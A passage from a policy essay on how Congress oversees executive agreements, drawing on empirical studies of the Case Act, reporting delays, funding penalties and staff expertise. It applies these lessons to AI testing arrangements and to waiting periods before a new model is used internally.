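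The wait would help Congress only if the developer had to tell the government when it began. Anthropic's voluntary version gives committees no right to that information. A law could require developers to give notice when training ends and submit test results halfway through the wait, and it could let an official extend the wait if the tests found a serious problem. Developers would probably ask for an exception so they could use a new model to fix urgent security flaws. Congress would have to define that exception narrowly because the same coding skills can improve the next model.

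The overall delay would be smaller than the length of the wait suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They estimated that a 60-day wait before each new model is used in research would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months in total. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on one model of how AI progress will accelerate, but the reasoning is sensible. Four months is also much less time than Congress has usually needed to pass an AI law.

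The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If releases also speed up, committees conducting 30-day reviews will have more models to review each year and, without more staff, less time for each. Congress could require a new review only when a model crosses a set capability threshold, so that minor updates don't take up time members need for dangerous models.

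## What legislative checks change and where they fail

Congress has never blocked a deal under its review laws, and its checks have changed what presidents disclose more than what they agree to. The best evidence on disclosure comes from law professors Oona Hathaway of Yale, Curtis Bradley of Chicago and Jack Goldsmith of Harvard, who sued for the government's records.

### Two studies of American agreements

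Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, examined whether the State Department had obeyed the Case Act. They used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain 5,689 of the one-page memos that the department attached to unclassified agreements sent to Congress, covering January 1989 to January 2017. They compared the memos with two government websites and a commercial database, HeinOnline, and interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers.

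HeinOnline contained 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. The professors checked a random sample of 92 and judged that up to half might not have needed reporting, for example because they were Senate treaties, non-binding or trivial. They concluded that well over a thousand apparently unreported agreements should have gone to Congress.

The department may have reported some of these agreements and then lost the memos. It told the professors that it had misfiled its records on the agreement that kept almost 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan after 2014. The lawyers the professors interviewed generally blamed accidental omissions and short staffing, and at one point in the early 2000s the department's treaty office had only two attorneys. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the department concealed agreements deliberately, though it is strong evidence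 of disorder.

Fewer than half of the memos cited a law that clearly authorised a binding agreement, and almost a fifth cited authorities that, in the professors' view, gave no support. The public could not check these justifications because the department did not publish the memos. Its main online series contained only 31 per cent of the agreements it had reported to Congress.

Congress adopted several of the professors' proposals in the 2022 amendment. The State Department can no longer leave an agreement unpublished because it thinks the public has too little interest in it, and it must publish the legal authority for each one. Congress also extended the law to cover some non-binding instruments, a gap the professors had identified. The requirement for each agency to appoint a compliance officer originated in a 2017 proposal by Bob Corker, then the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign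 Relations Committee.

The second study, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), draws on more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal non-binding instruments from 34 agencies. To collect them, the researchers searched agency websites, filed 23 information requests and sued three departments. The number of formal instruments rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. By 2016, the non-binding documents in this incomplete collection were starting to outnumber the binding agreements the State Department had reported to Congress.

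Hollis credits both studies with prompting the 2022 amendment. The second appeared in print only after Congress had passed the amendment, so the first probably had more influence. But the second is more useful for judging the amendment because it shows roughly how much the new rules leave out.

### Do stricter rules push governments towards other instruments?

If Congress tightens the rules for one kind of agreement, officials may switch to another. Hathaway and her co-authors warned in 2020 that better reporting of binding agreements could encourage agencies to make non-binding ones. The two kinds can be close substitutes. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a binding agreement with Vietnam to exchange nuclear safety information and a non-binding one with Australia, with little difference in content. At the time, the Case Act required the State Department to report only the agreement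 with Vietnam.

One of the commission's officials told the researchers that agencies in some countries, including Australia, can sign only non-binding arrangements themselves. A binding version has to go to a higher level of government and can take years, so the commission's preference for the non-binding form does not show that it was avoiding Congress. Other American officials had different reasons for preferring the non-binding form. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, often uses it because the agency could not keep a binding promise if it lost its funding.

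There is better evidence that presidents choose non-binding instruments to avoid a vote. The Obama administration insisted that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the American emissions pledge under the Paris climate agreement be non-binding, largely because Congress would probably have rejected them. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". A duty to report an agreement is a much smaller obstacle than a vote, so it gives officials less reason to switch to a non-binding instrument.

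The timing also does not settle whether governments use non-binding instruments to avoid legislative checks. Congress began requiring reports on binding agreements in 1972, but the use of non-binding instruments accelerated more than three decades later. It also grew in countries without a Case Act. A Mexican legal scholar told Bradley and colleagues that 70 per cent of the agreements sent to Mexico's foreign ministry for review were non-binding. Many of these countries have parliamentary procedures for treaties, so avoidance could still be part of the explanation.

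The first 18 months under the 2022 amendment show no sign of a rapid shift away from binding agreements. Of the 311 items that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 223 were binding and 88 were non-binding. That is about 149 binding agreements a year, compared with the 148 a year that the United States signed under President Obama. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of count and the period is short. The amendment also tightened the rules for both kinds of agreement at once, which reduced the advantage of switching.

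The department seems to have applied the significance test more broadly than the professors feared, given the 88 non-binding items it has reported. They had noted that its yearly digest of "significant" legal developments mentioned only 112 formal non-binding instruments between 1989 and 2019, fewer than four a year. Under the amendment, the department has reported nearly 60 a year.

But nobody knows what share of all non-binding instruments those 88 are, because agencies do not have to list the ones they judge insignificant. Some texts may also be missing from government files, since the executive branch appears to have lost the texts of many commercial deals with other countries, according to *Trade Transparency*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review. The count also doesn't show whether an official ever dropped or softened a promise because Congress would see it, which would be the most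 valuable effect of a reporting law.

The Case Act's exclusion for defence and intelligence authorities probably leaves out more non-binding instruments than the Act discloses. In response to the professors' lawsuit, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements from 1989 to 2019. That is roughly 190 a year, about three times the rate at which the State Department now reports non-binding instruments from the rest of the government. Many of the Defense Department's agreements may be routine, but Congress cannot use the Act to check.

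Officials could move a sensitive AI exchange from CAISI to the NSA to use the exclusion. There is no public evidence that they have, but the exclusion would conceal most of the evidence if they had. The June 2026 executive order has already moved much of the testing towards the NSA, whatever the reason. A committee could ask CAISI which exchanges with foreign institutes it has ended or transferred to a defence or intelligence agency since the order. CAISI could answer without revealing what the NSA does with those exchanges.

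### Withholding money from late agreements

Congress has twice tried to enforce the Case Act by withholding money. If an agreement missed the reporting deadline, a 1987 law barred agencies from spending funds to carry it out until Congress received the text. The rule applied in 1988 and 1989. Congress revived it for 2005 to 2007 after a House committee learned that the State Department had failed to send more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997.

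Hathaway and colleagues collected the figures on late reporting up to 2013, and the last row comes from the 2026 audit by GAO.

| Period | Funding penalty | Share reported late |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | None | 25% |
| 1981 | None | 27% |
| 1993–1999 | None | 13.5% |
| 2006–2013 | Until 2007 | About 40% |
| October 2023–March 2025 | None | 29% |

The last figure uses a different deadline and includes non-binding instruments, so the periods are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a lasting improvement. The first penalty had ended years before the drop in the 1990s, so the drop is hard to credit to it. The 13.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because some of the 600 missing agreements may date from the late 1990s, and the department could not have counted them as late if it had never reported them.

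The 40 per cent figure combines the end of the second penalty with the six years that followed, so it cannot show whether officials were more punctual while the money was at risk.

Nixon (2026) argues in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the penalty was weak partly because it ended as soon as Congress received the text, so an official who was caught could send the agreement and get the money back. Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes automatically freezing spending for any late agreement and letting only a vote in Congress lift the freeze. That would give agencies a much stronger reason to submit agreements on time.

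A freeze could also punish the wrong people. The State Department blamed its own offices for 290 of the 643 late agreements from 2006 to 2013. If a State Department office lost the paperwork, freezing CAISI's joint research would do little to discipline that office and might stop useful safety work until Congress voted. A freeze would also have little effect on a non-binding memorandum that needs no new money.

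Congress could direct the penalty at the office responsible for the delay, perhaps by withholding part of its travel budget. It did something similar in the defence law of December 2025, which withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied video of military strikes on boats. For this to work under the Case Act, the State Department would have to record which office submitted each agreement late, as GAO recommended. Congress should probably also fund enough treaty staff, since a penalty cannot prevent delays caused by a shortage of attorneys.

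### Do approved agreements last longer?

A legislative vote might make an agreement more durable because it shows that support extends beyond the current president. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested part of this idea by measuring how long American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 stayed in force, using the State Department's published lists. Treaties approved by the Senate lasted longer than congressional-executive agreements, which are binding agreements that Congress authorises by ordinary law.

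Nyarko was mostly comparing a Senate vote on a finished text with an earlier grant of permission, because Congress had authorised nearly all the congressional-executive agreements before anyone negotiated them, often in general terms. The study did not cover non-binding instruments. Presidents also choose which form to use, and they may send the Senate the commitments they already expect to last, so the vote could be a sign of durability without causing it.

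Foreign partners sometimes value a legislative vote. Nyarko quotes the political scientist Lisa Martin, who found that American allies have at times asked the United States to turn executive agreements into treaties to signal long-term commitment. When President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on nuclear weapons, President Putin insisted on a binding one, and the two signed a treaty in 2002. For routine cooperation between agencies, though, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission official saw a growing preference in Europe for non-binding arrangements.

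The two Obama agreements are the usual examples of how quickly a later president can leave an agreement made without legislative approval. President Trump left the Iran deal in May 2018, less than three years after Obama's negotiators concluded it. He took the United States out of the Paris agreement in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. By contrast, the Senate-approved treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles lasted 31 years before Trump withdrew from it.

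A vote might not have saved either agreement. Majorities in both houses opposed the Iran deal, so requiring their approval would probably have prevented it.

Some agreements survive a change of president without a vote in Congress because leaving them would have serious consequences. In February 2020 the Trump administration signed a non-binding agreement with the Taliban to withdraw American forces from Afghanistan. Biden extended the deadline from May to August 2021 and carried out the withdrawal. He argued that the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if the troops had stayed longer.

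AI cooperation has also survived one change of president. The Trump administration renewed the Biden-era partnership between CAISI and UK AISI and kept the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in revised form. Both administrations evidently found the work useful. A legislative vote would matter more for an agreement whose benefits come years after its costs, such as a shared laboratory, than for one that lets each side stop when the other does.

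### Expertise and time

Committees often lack the staff to use the information they already receive. Hathaway and her co-authors interviewed former congressional staff members, who agreed that they had no time to review Case Act reports carefully. None had checked whether the law cited in a memo supported the agreement. The foreign affairs committees had only a handful of lawyers for a huge range of subjects, and reviewing a report on AI testing would also require technical knowledge.

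Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board of members divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 studies and could challenge the executive on classified technology. In a 1984 paper for the office, Ashton Carter, a physicist with access to classified information who later became defence secretary, doubted that space-based weapons could provide a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it refused after outside experts had reviewed the work.

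A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics had complained that its studies took too long, a problem that would be worse with AI. The Government Accountability Office set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, which has restored some of the lost capacity. Its full assessments also take many months.

Fellowship programmes have placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Fellows can help with a hearing at a week's notice, which GAO usually can't. But they often leave after about a year, and outside donors pay many of them, which has led to complaints about the donors' influence on AI policy. A few permanent technical posts shared by the committees that oversee CAISI and the NSA would avoid both problems. The staff would need security clearances and pay competitive with AI companies'.

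Even with better staff, a legislature could not easily test a frontier model itself, and none is known to have tested one before its release. It would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access, along with secure computers and specialists who would otherwise work for the testing body. Legislators also oversee nuclear reactors without inspecting them, but they need someone independent to check the inspectors' work. For AI, that could be GAO's auditors or a national laboratory that repeats a few of the most important tests.

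### When the majority supports the executive

Better information does not help if the majority does not want to use it. Members of the president's party may agree with a deal or not want to embarrass their own side. Politicians can also value disclosure less once they have to provide it. Marco Rubio voted for the 2022 amendment as a senator and was Secretary of State when Lawfare sued his department for breaking it.

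The most useful remedies are therefore those that do not require the majority to act. The Case Act already provides two, letters from ranking members and audits by GAO, but neither can stop an agreement.

People outside government can do some of the oversight. A current congressional lawyer told Hathaway and her co-authors that staff depend on think tanks and advocacy groups to flag important issues. Their study is a good example, because congressional committees had been receiving the memos it analysed for decades. But outsiders can examine only what the government publishes or a court makes it release. If committees are short of staff or unwilling to act, publishing an AI agreement may do more for oversight than sending it to them.

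### Foreign governments and volunteers

A legislature cannot make a foreign government keep its commitments, and a binding agreement often cannot either. Bradley and his co-authors point out that governments keep both binding and nonbinding agreements largely because of self-interest, reputation and the expectation of reciprocity. Congress can influence these incentives by controlling what the United States gives in return, as it did with shrimp imports.

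Companies that volunteer for testing can also stop participating, as UK AISI found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A legislature has more power over companies than over foreign governments because it can replace a voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. The EU did this for developers of general-purpose models in its AI Act, though such duties are harder to enforce when the developer is abroad.

If neither a foreign government nor a company will accept a binding duty, officials can still arrange the exchange in stages. In 2009 the United States and China signed a memorandum on joint research into energy-efficient buildings. Each side promised to invest in the work and share the results, so either could stop contributing if the other did. CAISI could similarly exchange test methods with a foreign institute one set at a time. Before each new stage, Congress could require a short report confirming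 that the partner had delivered its share. A staged exchange would not work for a frontier model's weights, because the recipient could keep using them after cooperation ended.
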